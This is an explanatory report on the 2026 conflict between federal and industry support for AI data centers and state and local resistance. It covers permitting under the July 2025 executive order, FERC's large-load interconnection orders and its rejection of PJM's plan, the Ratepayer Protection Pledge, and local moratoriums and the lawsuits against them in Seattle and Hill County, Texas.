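# Federal support for AI data centers and state and local resistance in 2026

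## Who decides whether a data center gets built

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers and the equipment that connects, powers and cools them. Banks, hospitals and websites have relied on data centers for decades. Training and running large artificial intelligence (AI) models takes so much computation that developers now build hyperscale data centers, very large sites that usually draw tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity. In 2026 the US government and the biggest technology companies pushed to build these sites faster. Over the same months, many towns, counties and states paused them, limited their use of power and water, or took away their tax breaks. Both could happen at once because no single authority in the United States approves a data center. Ten or more bodies, most of them not federal, can each control part of the decision.

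### What a site needs

A data center first needs land. Project Bolt, a planned campus in Pennsylvania, could take up 700 acres and hold 18 buildings at a cost of $15 billion, according to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. The site also needs a great deal of electricity. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), from the same office, attributes roughly half of a data center's demand to the computers and another 40% to the systems that cool them. Cooling often takes water too, thousands of gallons a day at most sites, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026).

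A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, as miles per hour is a rate of travel. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.2 kilowatts on average. A 100 MW data center running at full power all year would use 876,000 megawatt-hours, as much electricity as about 83,000 such homes. Few sites run at full power all the time, but at 80% the data center would still use as much as about 67,000 homes. Companies wanted to build five data centers in Seattle with a combined maximum of 369 MW, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compared to about a third of the city's daily energy use.

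Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. The Department of Energy study that Lawson and colleagues cite projected that this share would reach between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, a range wide enough to justify caution about all such forecasts.

Most data center laws define the sites they cover by megawatts, and the thresholds differ widely. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on faster permits starts at 100 MW. A Maine bill that the governor vetoed in April 2026 started at 20 MW, and some state reporting bills start at 10 MW.

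Finally, a data center needs a connection to the grid, the network of power plants and lines that serves everyone else. Interconnection means the study, agreement and equipment that join a customer or a power plant to that network. A large load, a single customer big enough to need its own grid study, may have to wait for new lines or plants, which typically take several years longer to build than the data center does. Some developers plan to avoid the wait by building their own power plants. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which a quarter of planned data center capacity would get its power that way, and by mid-2026 just 2.2% of those private plants' announced capacity was running. The local utility is still the supplier for most projects.

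### Who holds which power

Cities and counties control zoning, the rules on what may be built on each piece of land. A city council or county commission can rezone a farm for industry, refuse to, or attach conditions on noise and appearance. It may also adopt a moratorium, which temporarily halts accepting, processing or approving applications, or a ban, which lasts until it is repealed. The state grants these powers, and its legislature can withdraw them. West Virginia's legislature did so when it prohibited counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way", as The Regulatory Review notes. Lawyers use the term preemption when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's.

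States control much of the process. Their agencies issue most of the environmental permits. Their legislatures set state taxes, and 38 states offer data centers some kind of tax incentive. Their utility commissions approve the retail rates that households and businesses pay for electricity. States began regulating rates in the early 1900s, when they gave utilities local monopolies and in return required them to serve everyone at approved rates. When a data center needs a new substation, a state commission usually decides how much of the cost the data center pays and how much other customers pay.

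The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances, and wholesale power sales, in which power plants sell to utilities. Grid operators run the transmission system and the power market under FERC's rules. The largest grid operator, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia.

A 300 MW data center fits this scheme badly because it buys electricity for its own use, like a retail customer, but usually connects directly to the transmission lines that FERC regulates. For decades, buying power for their own use was enough to put even steel mills and refineries under state oversight as retail customers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or rewrite their rules for large loads. In doing so, it claimed exclusive authority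 over the terms of interstate transmission service for these customers, including the studies that determine which grid upgrades they need. It left the states to regulate the terms of retail sales, the choice of which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

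The commission has since applied that line against a grid operator, PJM. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported in October that the commission objected to PJM's scheme for curtailing large loads without matching new generation because it intruded on state jurisdiction. The POWER Up Act, a Senate bill, would expand FERC's role by giving it authority over the connection of loads of 100 MW or more to interstate transmission, but would, in S&P Global's summary, preserve state and local authority over siting, permitting and construction. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states.

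Federal agencies also control federal land, where they can approve a data center without the local town's consent. In the summer of 2026, the Bureau of Land Management, which administers public land, approved one on a tract within Boulder City, Nevada, without any local input. *Trump is losing the battle with public opinion on data centers* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reported that the city will still have to provide emergency services and some utilities, and that its council voted unanimously to appeal.

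An executive order has much less effect on private land because it directs only federal agencies. MultiState, a government-relations firm that tracks state bills, noted in April 2026 that the July 2025 order does not preempt state permits, zoning laws or energy regulation.

### One 300 MW project, approval by approval

Suppose a developer wants to build a 300 MW data center on farmland at the edge of a small town in PJM's territory. At full power it would use as much electricity as 250,000 homes. The developer plans to buy power from the local utility, keep diesel generators for outages, and fill in a corner of a wetland to make room for the last building.

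The town council has to rezone the farm, after public notice and hearings, and then approve the site plan and the building permits. These decisions are all local, and courts can overturn them if officials don't follow the required procedure. In Prince William County, Virginia, courts threw out project approvals because officials had not met the legal requirements on notice. The town's water utility must also agree to supply the cooling water. No federal permit covers that supply, because the Clean Water Act governs what a site discharges into rivers and wetlands, not how much water it takes from a utility.

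The diesel generators need an air permit. The federal Clean Air Act requires it, but a state or local agency normally issues it under a plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. Generators that run only in emergencies usually count as minor sources of pollution, which makes this one of the easier steps. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025 and listed 184 air construction permits for them, mostly for backup diesel engines. Federal law also requires a permit to discharge stormwater from the building site, and a state agency usually issues it.

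Filling the wetland requires the first truly federal permit. The US Army Corps of Engineers must approve the fill, except in certain waters in Michigan and New Jersey, where the state does. The developer must give the Corps a state certificate that the discharge will meet water quality rules, so the state also has a say in the federal permit.

The site would then need a grid connection. At several hundred megawatts, it would typically connect at the transmission level, and the transmission provider or local utility would study whether the lines can carry the load. FERC regulates the transmission rules for these studies but does not approve the data center. In November 2026, PJM proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would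 be quick, since interconnection can hold up a project for as long as six or seven years. A long enough delay can kill a project even if it has every approval it needs. Because interconnection can take so long, ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* suggests that access to power, water and transmission capacity may be the permit that matters most.

The developer still needs a retail supply contract on terms the state utility commission allows. If the utility must build a new high-voltage line, the state approves the route. FERC has backstop power to site some interstate lines, but only in areas the Department of Energy has designated. As of December 2025, the department had finalized no such areas. The developer will also want the state's tax exemption, which the legislature can repeal.

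The wetland permit is the only one on that list that a federal agency issues. The developer may not need it if they shrink the last building and keep its power line clear of streams. Other choices would involve federal agencies again, as the Congressional Research Service's account of energy permits shows.

| If the developer also wants | It needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines on the site as the main power source | A stricter air permit, if emissions pass the "major source" threshold | Usually the state, under federal law |
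| A new gas pipeline within the state | Siting approval | The state |
| A new interstate gas pipeline | A certificate of public convenience and necessity | FERC (federal) |
| A new or restarted nuclear reactor | A license | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (federal) |
| A new or larger private hydropower plant | A license, plus a state water quality certificate | FERC (federal), with the state |
| A site on federal land, or a power line across it | A lease or other authorization | The agency that runs the land (federal) |
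| Underground storage of carbon dioxide | An injection well permit | EPA (federal), or a state that has taken over the program |

A data center may still be blocked after it is approved. Trenton, Ohio, amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district and approved plans for a 250 MW one. In November 2026, the town's voters barred any above 25 MW. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that the developer, Prologis, sued. Prologis claims a vested right, which is a legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the developer obtained its permits or relied on them.

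### What the law firms told developers

In May 2026 several law firms that advise developers described the federal push and the local response as out of step. Marini (2026), in *Out Of Synch*, a May 18 article for the firm Sheppard Mullin, wrote that the federal government and many large companies supported data centers but that state and local governments often did not. He named three tools that state lawmakers were using: moratoriums, resource restrictions (limits on power and water, or duties to supply, reuse or report them) and prohibitions on tax benefits. The headline refers to opposition "at the local level", but his examples are all state bills. Of these, only a Maine act ending some tax incentives for new data centers had become law. North Carolina's HB 1063 was still a proposal, and Maine's moratorium bill, LD 307, had failed after a veto.

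The other two firms focused on local governments. K&L Gates' *People vs. Machines* (2026), published the next day, began with a one-year moratorium in Hill County, Texas, then listed other kinds of backlash around the country. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had removed officials who supported a data center, and voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had required approval for data center tax incentives. Davis Wright Tremaine described cities acting where state legislatures had stalled. Seattle, for example, was considering a pause after a Washington State bill failed in March. The firm also cited Anchorage, which chose to write conditions for data centers, such as rules on noise and proof of utility capacity, instead of stopping them.

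MultiState had drawn much the same contrast on April 14. It also wrongly expected Maine to become the first state with a moratorium. The governor vetoed the measure ten days later.

K&L Gates ends its alert by describing its own Texas lawyers and lobbyists, and MultiState advertises a subscription for tracking data center bills. These firms gain when clients worry about local politics, so they may exaggerate how dangerous the opposition is. Their legal claim is better supported, since FERC and the Congressional Research Service describe the same division of powers. People outside the firms also agree that state and local approval matters in practice. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Hoplamazian that most of the permits a data center needs are local, and Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, ranked zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connection and supply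 chains as bigger constraints than federal permitting.

Marini urged developers to meet communities early, plan for on-site power and reclaimed water, and offer community benefit agreements like those offshore wind companies use. K&L Gates told them to hire lawyers who know the local zoning rules, follow every notice and hearing requirement exactly, and not count on standard contract clauses about unforeseen events to cover a political reversal. Davis Wright Tremaine recommended backup locations, early talks with the utility, and careful records of each approval, since moratorium bills often exempt projects already under way. None of the three advised developers to rely on the federal government to overrule a county that opposes a project.

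In June, Scott Segal of another firm, Bracewell (2026), was more confident that the projects would go ahead. He told Bloomberg Law that "in no event" would the country end up not building data centers. The article raised the possibility of federal preemption of local bans and pointed to earlier fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines. But FERC can approve interstate pipeline routes because Congress gave it that power in the Natural Gas Act, and Congress has passed no equivalent law for data centers.

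## What federal and corporate support consists of

Federal support for data centers consists mostly of faster federal permits, access to federal land, and pressure on grid operators to connect large customers sooner. The administration has also promoted a pledge by technology companies to protect ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated rates) from the cost of serving data centers. The companies provide the capital and sign the power contracts.

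### The July 2025 order on permits, money and land

President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on July 23, 2025. The order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI, including training and running models, simulation and generating synthetic data. The definition excludes ordinary cloud storage sites of any size. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next* (2025) presented the order to clients as a strategic opportunity.

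The order also covers what an AI data center depends on, including transmission lines, gas pipelines, transformers, chips, networking equipment and power plants. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, along with any other "dispatchable baseload" source, meaning steady power that operators can call on when needed. It does not list wind or solar.

To get help, a project must have at least $500 million committed by its sponsor, add more than 100 MW of load, protect national security, or be designated by one of four cabinet secretaries. Any AI data center that fits the order's definition passes the 100 MW test, so the other tests matter mainly to suppliers. A transformer factory with a $500 million commitment, for example, can qualify even if it uses little power. The secretaries can designate only projects that fit the order's definitions, so a 60 MW data center would not qualify.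 *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a White House fact sheet, described this last test more loosely, as if the secretaries could select other data centers too.

The environmental provisions concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions before taking them. An agency can skip the full study if it has adopted a "categorical exclusion" for that kind of action because it normally has no significant effect. The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers, and told the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones.

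It also narrowed what counts as a major federal action. If federal loans, grants or tax incentives cover less than half of a project's cost, agencies should presume that the government lacks substantial control over the project. A $900 million federal loan to a $2 billion campus, for example, would not by itself trigger a review.

The changes to NEPA do not help a developer whose project needs no federal permit, land or money, because NEPA never applied to it. They also do not affect the environmental review laws of some states, including New York and California.

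The permit provisions could affect more projects on private land. The order directs the EPA to change rules that affect qualifying projects, including rules under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. States issue most air permits under federal standards, so a looser federal rule could make a state permit easier to get, though states can generally keep stricter rules.

The order also gave the Army 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to decide whether data centers need their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and rivers. A nationwide permit approves a class of work in advance, so a developer who meets its conditions can avoid applying for an individual permit. Under such a permit, the developer of the 300 MW campus could fill the corner of the wetland with less paperwork, but the state would keep its authority over water quality.

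Another provision uses FAST-41, a 2015 law that created a public dashboard of federal permitting schedules. The council that runs the dashboard may add qualifying projects and publish the dates by which agencies should finish their reviews. Publishing these dates puts some pressure on federal agencies but not on county commissions.

The order's promise of money is vague. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to launch an initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project produces. It gives no sum and makes all of this subject to available appropriations. Congress therefore controls any new money, and only Congress can write a new federal tax break. The order also directs agencies to look for existing programs that could help, which is a more practical instruction. The order creates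 no right enforceable in court, so a developer who gets nothing has no claim under it.

Federal land is the strongest tool in the order. The order directs the Departments of the Interior and Energy to offer sites after consulting industry, and to consult the Department of Commerce about which companies should get them. It also directs the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable land on military bases and lease it competitively. The approval in Boulder City, Nevada, showed that a federal landowner can go ahead without the town's consent. But a federal site still needs power, and the local utility or grid operator controls the connection. The order also directs the EPA to look for contaminated industrial land that developers could reuse, though local zoning still applies where that land is private.

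The order carries out part of America's AI Action Plan, which the administration announced the same month. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) linked the order to Pillar II of the plan, which treats AI infrastructure as central to economic and national security policy. The plan is a statement of policy, and the order shortens only the federal steps, which may come to a single wetland permit for a campus on private land. The trade publication said the two documents could amount to "a radical shift" in how the country develops data centers, which seems too strong for most projects.

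### The Energy Department's proposal on grid access

Grid access affects many more projects. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the grid. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC but leaves the final decision to the commissioners. His proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency asks for comments before drafting a rule.

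The department suggested that the rules cover customers of 20 MW or more that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, the department wanted standard study deposits and joint studies of new loads and new power plants. It also wanted customers to pay 100% of the cost of network upgrades, meaning the new or larger lines and equipment that their connections require.

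FERC already regulates how power plants connect to the grid, and the Energy Department argued that connecting large customers is also part of transmission service. It said these connections directly affect the wholesale rates FERC oversees, and that FERC could regulate them without infringing on state authority over retail sales or siting. State regulators were not persuaded, because FERC had historically not regulated customers' connections. Nearly 175 commenters filed more than 3,500 pages of comments.

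In December 2025, FERC decided a case about co-located loads in PJM, meaning data centers that share a site with a power plant. It declined to address the details of Wright's proposal. It claimed authority over the power plant's connection and the transmission service involved, but affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales, where power plants go and what kinds get built, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

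### Six orders instead of a national rule

On June 18, 2026, FERC opened six cases, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, instead of issuing the draft national rule many people had expected. Tamborrino and Kirkland (2026) wrote in *Energy regulator dives into fight over data center connections* that the commission was under pressure from the White House, large technology companies and governors. Sorg and Paullin (2026) wrote in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did less than the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

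Each case concerns a tariff, the filed document that sets a grid operator's rates and terms. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC can find that a tariff is unjust or unreasonable and require a new one. It made preliminary findings against all six operators and gave them 60 days to defend their tariffs or propose changes. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) cited "a host of urgent challenges" in serving large loads while keeping power reliable and affordable.

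FERC defined a large load as a commercial or industrial customer at a single site with peak demand of 50 MW or more, connecting at above 69 kilovolts. This excludes a 30 MW data center, which the Energy Department's proposal could have covered. FERC said studies for large loads should take no more than 60 to 90 days, while at some operators they often take about nine months. It also wanted applicants to meet stricter requirements as a study goes on and to disclose similar pending requests, because speculative applications slow the queue.

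Data centers that can cut their demand when the grid is strained could get new kinds of transmission service. One would let them connect before grid upgrades are finished and use whatever capacity is available. They would need equipment that keeps them within their limits. FERC also asked for faster studies of power plants that serve a data center no more than two substations away, because a nearby plant puts less strain on the wider network.

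Two parts of the orders concern other customers' bills. If a utility spent $100 million on upgrades for the 300 MW campus and the developer then canceled, the utility would ordinarily recover that money from its other transmission customers. FERC wants a cost recovery agreement in place first, with a minimum payment and collateral, so that whoever requested the service bears the loss. FERC also objected to letting large loads subtract the output of their own generators when operators calculate their transmission charges. A data center with generators on site still relies on the grid for stability and backup.

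The six regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). The regions had very different starting points.

| Grid operator | Position when FERC issued its orders |
|---|---|
| California ISO | The utilities that own the lines, not the operator, handle large customers' connections under their own rules |
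| ISO New England | No specific rules for large loads, and few data center proposals so far |
| MISO (Midwest and part of the South) | Data center capacity had grown 43% a year since 2020; reforms under discussion, with no filing date |
| New York ISO | Planned to file reliability reforms by December 2026 and rules for co-located loads in 2027 |
| PJM | No specific rules for connecting large loads; a separate case covered co-located loads |
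| Southwest Power Pool (central US) | Already had a fast study process, but no clear rules for co-located loads |

Most of North Carolina lies outside these regions, so the June orders do not directly change the rules for a typical data center there. FERC kept the original rulemaking open in case it decides to act in areas outside the regions, and two commissioners urged utilities in those areas to propose reforms without waiting.

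The orders distinguish the data center from the "eligible customer" that buys transmission service, which is usually the utility that sells the data center its power. FERC regulates the transmission purchase, and the state regulates the retail sale. FERC also reasoned that the cost of network upgrades affects transmission rates, which it regulates. This approach lets FERC do most of what the Energy Department wanted without claiming authority over every large customer's connection. States remain responsible for keeping data center costs out of other customers' retail bills, for example by creating separate rate classes.

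Law firms disagree about how well the orders would hold up in court. Wilson and Li think separate orders to operators already under FERC's jurisdiction are more durable against state challenges than a national rule would be. White & Case see a weakness in the evidence, most of which came from the national rulemaking and may not be enough to prove that a particular operator's tariff is unjust. Both could be right, because FERC took on less jurisdictional risk but must make its case region by region.

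Commissioner David LaCerte also warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). He called the warning "a statement of duty" and denied that it was a threat.

### FERC turns down PJM's plan

PJM was the hardest case because it expected to host as much as 70% of future US data centers and was running short of power plants. It projected 30,000 MW of new demand by 2030, equal to a hundred of the 300 MW campuses. In PJM's capacity auctions, plants commit to being available in a future year, and customers pay for that commitment on top of the electricity they use. The July 2026 auction, for 2028–29, secured 138,318 MW, 6,831 MW less than PJM's reliability requirement. Only 525 MW came from new plants or upgrades to old ones, according to the investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail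 Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

On August 13, PJM proposed letting new data centers of 50 MW or more connect without new power supply if they agreed to lose power first in a shortage, starting in June 2027. Data centers that brought their own new supply could avoid being cut first. PJM would also stop buying capacity for those that connected without new supply, beginning with the 2029–30 auction. Data centers could then connect sooner, and other customers would not have to compete with them for scarce capacity.

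FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It objected that the rules would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). FERC also thought the plan might be discriminatory. It accepted only the 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of customers with such loads.

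This is consistent with FERC's June orders, which asked operators to develop services for data centers that can reduce their demand. Under those orders, a utility could choose a limited transmission service on a data center's behalf, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed the obligation on the data center itself, which in most cases is a retail customer.

FERC respected the states' authority by rejecting parts of PJM's plan, but this also removed a protection for other customers in those states (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Each state must now decide for itself whether data centers should lose power first. PJM can submit another plan that avoids the legal problem.

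After the auction shortfall, PJM proposed a second plan, a one-time "backstop" purchase from new power plants. On September 29, FERC accepted the basic design but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, and ordered a hearing on how to divide the cost. PJM had planned to start taking offers on September 30 and had to delay. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) covers the reaction of the commission's chair, Laura Swett.

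PJM first aimed for 6,800 MW in that purchase. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that by early November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it could be as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads. A drop of about 90% in a few months is a strong reason to distrust these forecasts. If PJM had bought the full amount, someone would have had to pay for plants to serve data centers that the utilities no longer expected.

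The June orders gave operators 60 days to respond and up to 90 more on request, which extended the deadline to mid-November. Major operators filed their proposals on November 16. Patel (2026) counted five sets of reforms in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. Howland reported that PJM proposed the joint one-year review of loads and power plants, while others concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information on costs. PJM's review would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC had in mind for studying a large load, though the comparison is imperfect because PJM would also study new power plants. The slower review might still get a project running sooner if it brings loads and power plants together.

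### Power that companies pay for themselves

Technology companies also support the build-out by signing contracts for electricity. On October 6, three days before FERC rejected PJM's plan, Google agreed to buy 890 MW of new nuclear output from the power company Constellation for 20 years. The output will come from upgrades to 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion and expects to finish the first upgrade by 2028 and to supply the full 890 MW by the end of 2032.

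Gayed treats the deal as proof that private contracts can succeed where PJM's auction failed. He calculates that capacity payments at the auction's capped price of $325 per MW per day would take about 41 years to cover the investment. This overstates the gap because it leaves out the reactors' revenue from selling electricity. Still, a 20-year contract gives a plant owner much more certainty than an auction that covers a single year. Google's deal will also add more capacity than all the new plants and upgrades in the July auction.

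The same package includes a 15-year agreement for another 2,700 MW from existing plants, three-quarters of the total. This adds nothing to the region's supply, though it may keep old reactors running that might otherwise have closed. When a company says it has bought enough power for its data centers, other customers need to know how much of that power is new and when it will be available. A data center that opens in 2028 can draw power for years before the last upgrade is ready.

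### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Large technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, and governors joined in July. The pledge is meant to keep the cost of powering data centers off other customers' bills. The White House lists it among its key initiatives.

A pledge becomes binding when a company puts it into a contract or a regulator puts it into a tariff. The tariff would also apply to developers that never signed the pledge. The pledge itself does not change what a utility may charge. If a company that signed it later refused to pay for a substation, the utility would have to rely on its contract and tariff, and the state commission would decide what the tariff allows. Governors who join have limited control over rates, because in most states a separate commission sets them.

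The Energy Department has asked for some of those rules. In October 2026 it made a rare filing at FERC about PJM (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted PJM to be able to track whether a project opens, shrinks, or is delayed or canceled, which could "help assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible". Pledges require the same tracking, because nobody can hold a company to the cost of a power plant without a record of which project needed it.

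Opponents argue that data centers raise other people's bills, and the pledge is a partial concession to that argument. The administration does not accept that data centers have to raise bills, and in principle a large customer can lower them by sharing the fixed cost of lines that have spare capacity. But since October 2025 the administration has assumed that costs can spread to other customers unless the rules prevent it, so the department proposed charging large loads for all of their network upgrades. Swett, whose commission is independent of the department, said in June that "free riding" by data centers was not an option.

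The disagreement is therefore mostly about the remedy. The administration wants to build quickly and charge the companies, while many opponents want to stop building until the protections exist. The record so far gives the opponents some support. The department had proposed a payment covering 100% of upgrades, but FERC's June orders call for a minimum payment whose amount is not yet settled. *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not address how to divide the cost of network upgrades.

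A data center that pays for every line and transformer it needs can still raise the capacity auction price that other customers pay. In an auction the size of PJM's last one, an increase of $10 per MW per day adds about $505 million a year. The price cap currently prevents a further rise, but in one simulation, the July price without it was about $555 instead of $325. A company could avoid adding to the pressure on prices by bringing enough new supply before its data center opens. FERC rejected a PJM plan that would have addressed the problem directly by ending capacity purchases for data centers without new supply.

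## Local moratoriums and the lawsuits against them

Faster federal permits and grid studies do not help a developer whose county has stopped considering data centers. A city council or county board can do that with a single vote to adopt a moratorium. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers, usually to write standards for them rather than ban them outright. Developers have sued over several of these pauses. Cases in Texas, North Carolina and California depended on different legal questions, and the developers came out ahead on the moratorium in all three.

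### What a moratorium stops, and for how long

According to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper on moratorium law in all 50 states, a moratorium must be both temporary and tied to planning. The government must use the pause to study a land use problem or write rules for it. If officials do no planning, a court may decide that the stated purpose was a pretext and strike the moratorium down.

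Local moratoriums stop data center projects at different steps. Chatham County, North Carolina, stopped issuing permits for data centers. Hill County, Texas, which does not require building permits, barred developers from starting construction. Other moratoriums prevent planning staff from accepting applications, which can delay a developer longer because the review cannot begin until the moratorium ends. A county's moratorium usually covers only unincorporated areas, which are outside any city or town.

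A moratorium can take two legal forms. An interim zoning ordinance temporarily removes data centers from the uses allowed in a zoning district. Officials must follow the usual steps for a zoning change, including planning commission review, public notice and a hearing. A police power ordinance relies instead on a government's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. It requires fewer steps, but a judge can void it for skipping the zoning steps if the judge decides that it is really a land use regulation.

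State law determines whether a city or county may use either form. According to Bommarito, Pennsylvania and Virginia prohibit local moratoriums. North Carolina, California, Washington and several other states have statutes that allow them under certain conditions. In other states, local governments often have to argue that their general zoning or police powers allow moratoriums.

The conditions mostly concern the evidence for a moratorium and how long it can last. In North Carolina, a local government must describe the problem and the alternatives it considered, list the approvals it is suspending, justify the end date, and set out what it will do during the pause. A California county can adopt an emergency moratorium only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The first term lasts no more than 45 days, and extensions can bring the total to two years.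 *Supes Approve 45-Day Data Center Moratorium* (Cox, 2026) reports that Mendocino County supervisors used this procedure in September, approving a 45-day moratorium and scheduling a hearing for October 6 on a possible extension.

The median moratorium in Bommarito's data lasts 365 days. In the Triangle, the region around Raleigh, North Carolina, moratoriums range from six months in Raleigh to 18 months in Cary, according to a list from the public radio station WFAE (2026).

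Many local governments draft moratoriums badly. Bommarito analyzed 348 texts, including pauses on solar, wind and battery projects. Of these, 59% did not define the use they restricted, 77% contained no exemptions, and only about one in five had the detailed findings that courts expect. The lack of exemptions is a serious weakness because a developer who already holds a permit has one of the strongest cases against a pause.

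Other obstacles can look much the same to a developer who cannot build, but they work differently.

| Obstacle | Who imposes it | How long it lasts | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | City council or county board | Usually months, up to about two years | Wait, claim an exemption or sue |
| Ban | Council, board or voters | Until repeal | Build elsewhere, seek repeal or sue |
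| Zoning restriction | Council or board | Until the next amendment | Apply, and meet the conditions |
| Utility's refusal or delay | The utility, under its tariff and state rules | Until the grid has room | Pay for upgrades, bring its own power or complain to the state commission |

Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data center market, restricted data centers through zoning because it concluded that it could not lawfully adopt a blanket moratorium. The county had allowed data centers by right in some districts, so a project that met the written rules needed no discretionary approval. It now requires a special exception for each one. Anchorage similarly requires a conditional use permit, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, and limits data centers to commercial and industrial zones. In both places, developers can apply at any time, but officials can reject the project.

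A utility's decision about whether the grid can serve a data center is separate from a local government's decision about land use, and the two can conflict. In Chatham County, the developer says Duke Energy had found enough power for a data center that the county then blocked. A moratorium can also make it harder to secure power, because utilities and grid operators increasingly ask for proof of local approval before they reserve capacity. A developer without that proof may lose its place in the queue, and the resulting delay can outlast the moratorium.

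### Seattle pauses before it permits anything

Seattle's case is fairly typical. Four companies wanted to build the five data centers described earlier. Residents feared higher electricity rates and more strain on hydropower in a region prone to drought, and activist groups sent more than 54,000 letters to City Hall. Two of the companies withdrew. Mayor Katie Wilson said that the city had not permitted any new data centers and that her office was exploring a moratorium on siting them.

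Three Seattle council members then planned to propose a one-year pause so the city could study the effects of data centers and write policies to reduce the harm and increase the benefits. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine linked the timing to the state legislature, which was not expected to take up a new data center bill until 2027. The city has since adopted a moratorium on new data center sites while it studies their impact, according to WilmerHale's client alert *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

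A pause like this is fairly safe in court, partly because Washington state law allows moratoriums, so the city does not have to argue that it has the power. The law allows six months, or a year if the city adopts a work plan that says what its studies will cover. The city also acted before approving any of the projects. A company that has only inquired about a site has spent little in reliance on a permit, so it would struggle to claim a vested right to finish under the old rules.

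If the town adopted a moratorium before rezoning the farm, the developer of the 300 MW campus would probably have to wait. The developer would have a good claim to continue if the town had already issued building permits and the developer had begun pouring concrete.

### Hill County, Texas, and the power to pause

Hill County, in rural North Texas, had much weaker authority than Seattle. On May 12, 2026, its commissioners voted 3–2 to pause new data centers, power plants and large battery projects in unincorporated areas for up to a year. K&L Gates estimated that this put as many as eight planned data centers at risk. Supporters wanted time to study the effects on water, electricity demand, emergency services and local infrastructure.

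The commissioners knew before they voted that the measure might be unlawful. The county attorney, David Holmes, told them he did not believe they had the authority to pass it, and that no rewording would help. RCM Hill, LLC later sued. Its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) quotes the county judge, Shane Brassell, who presides over the commissioners, as saying "it's illegal" before he voted for the measure.

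RCM Hill filed the suit in federal court on May 27. It planned a 1,235 MW data center and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. The company mainly argued that Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives them, explicitly or by necessary implication, that courts resolve reasonable doubts against the county, and that no Texas law authorizes a county to halt construction. The state attorney general's office had reached the same conclusion in 2023 about another county's proposed pause on solar farms. RCM Hill also had a letter from Brassell confirming that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permits, so the county could not easily present the moratorium as a temporary change to its own land use rules.

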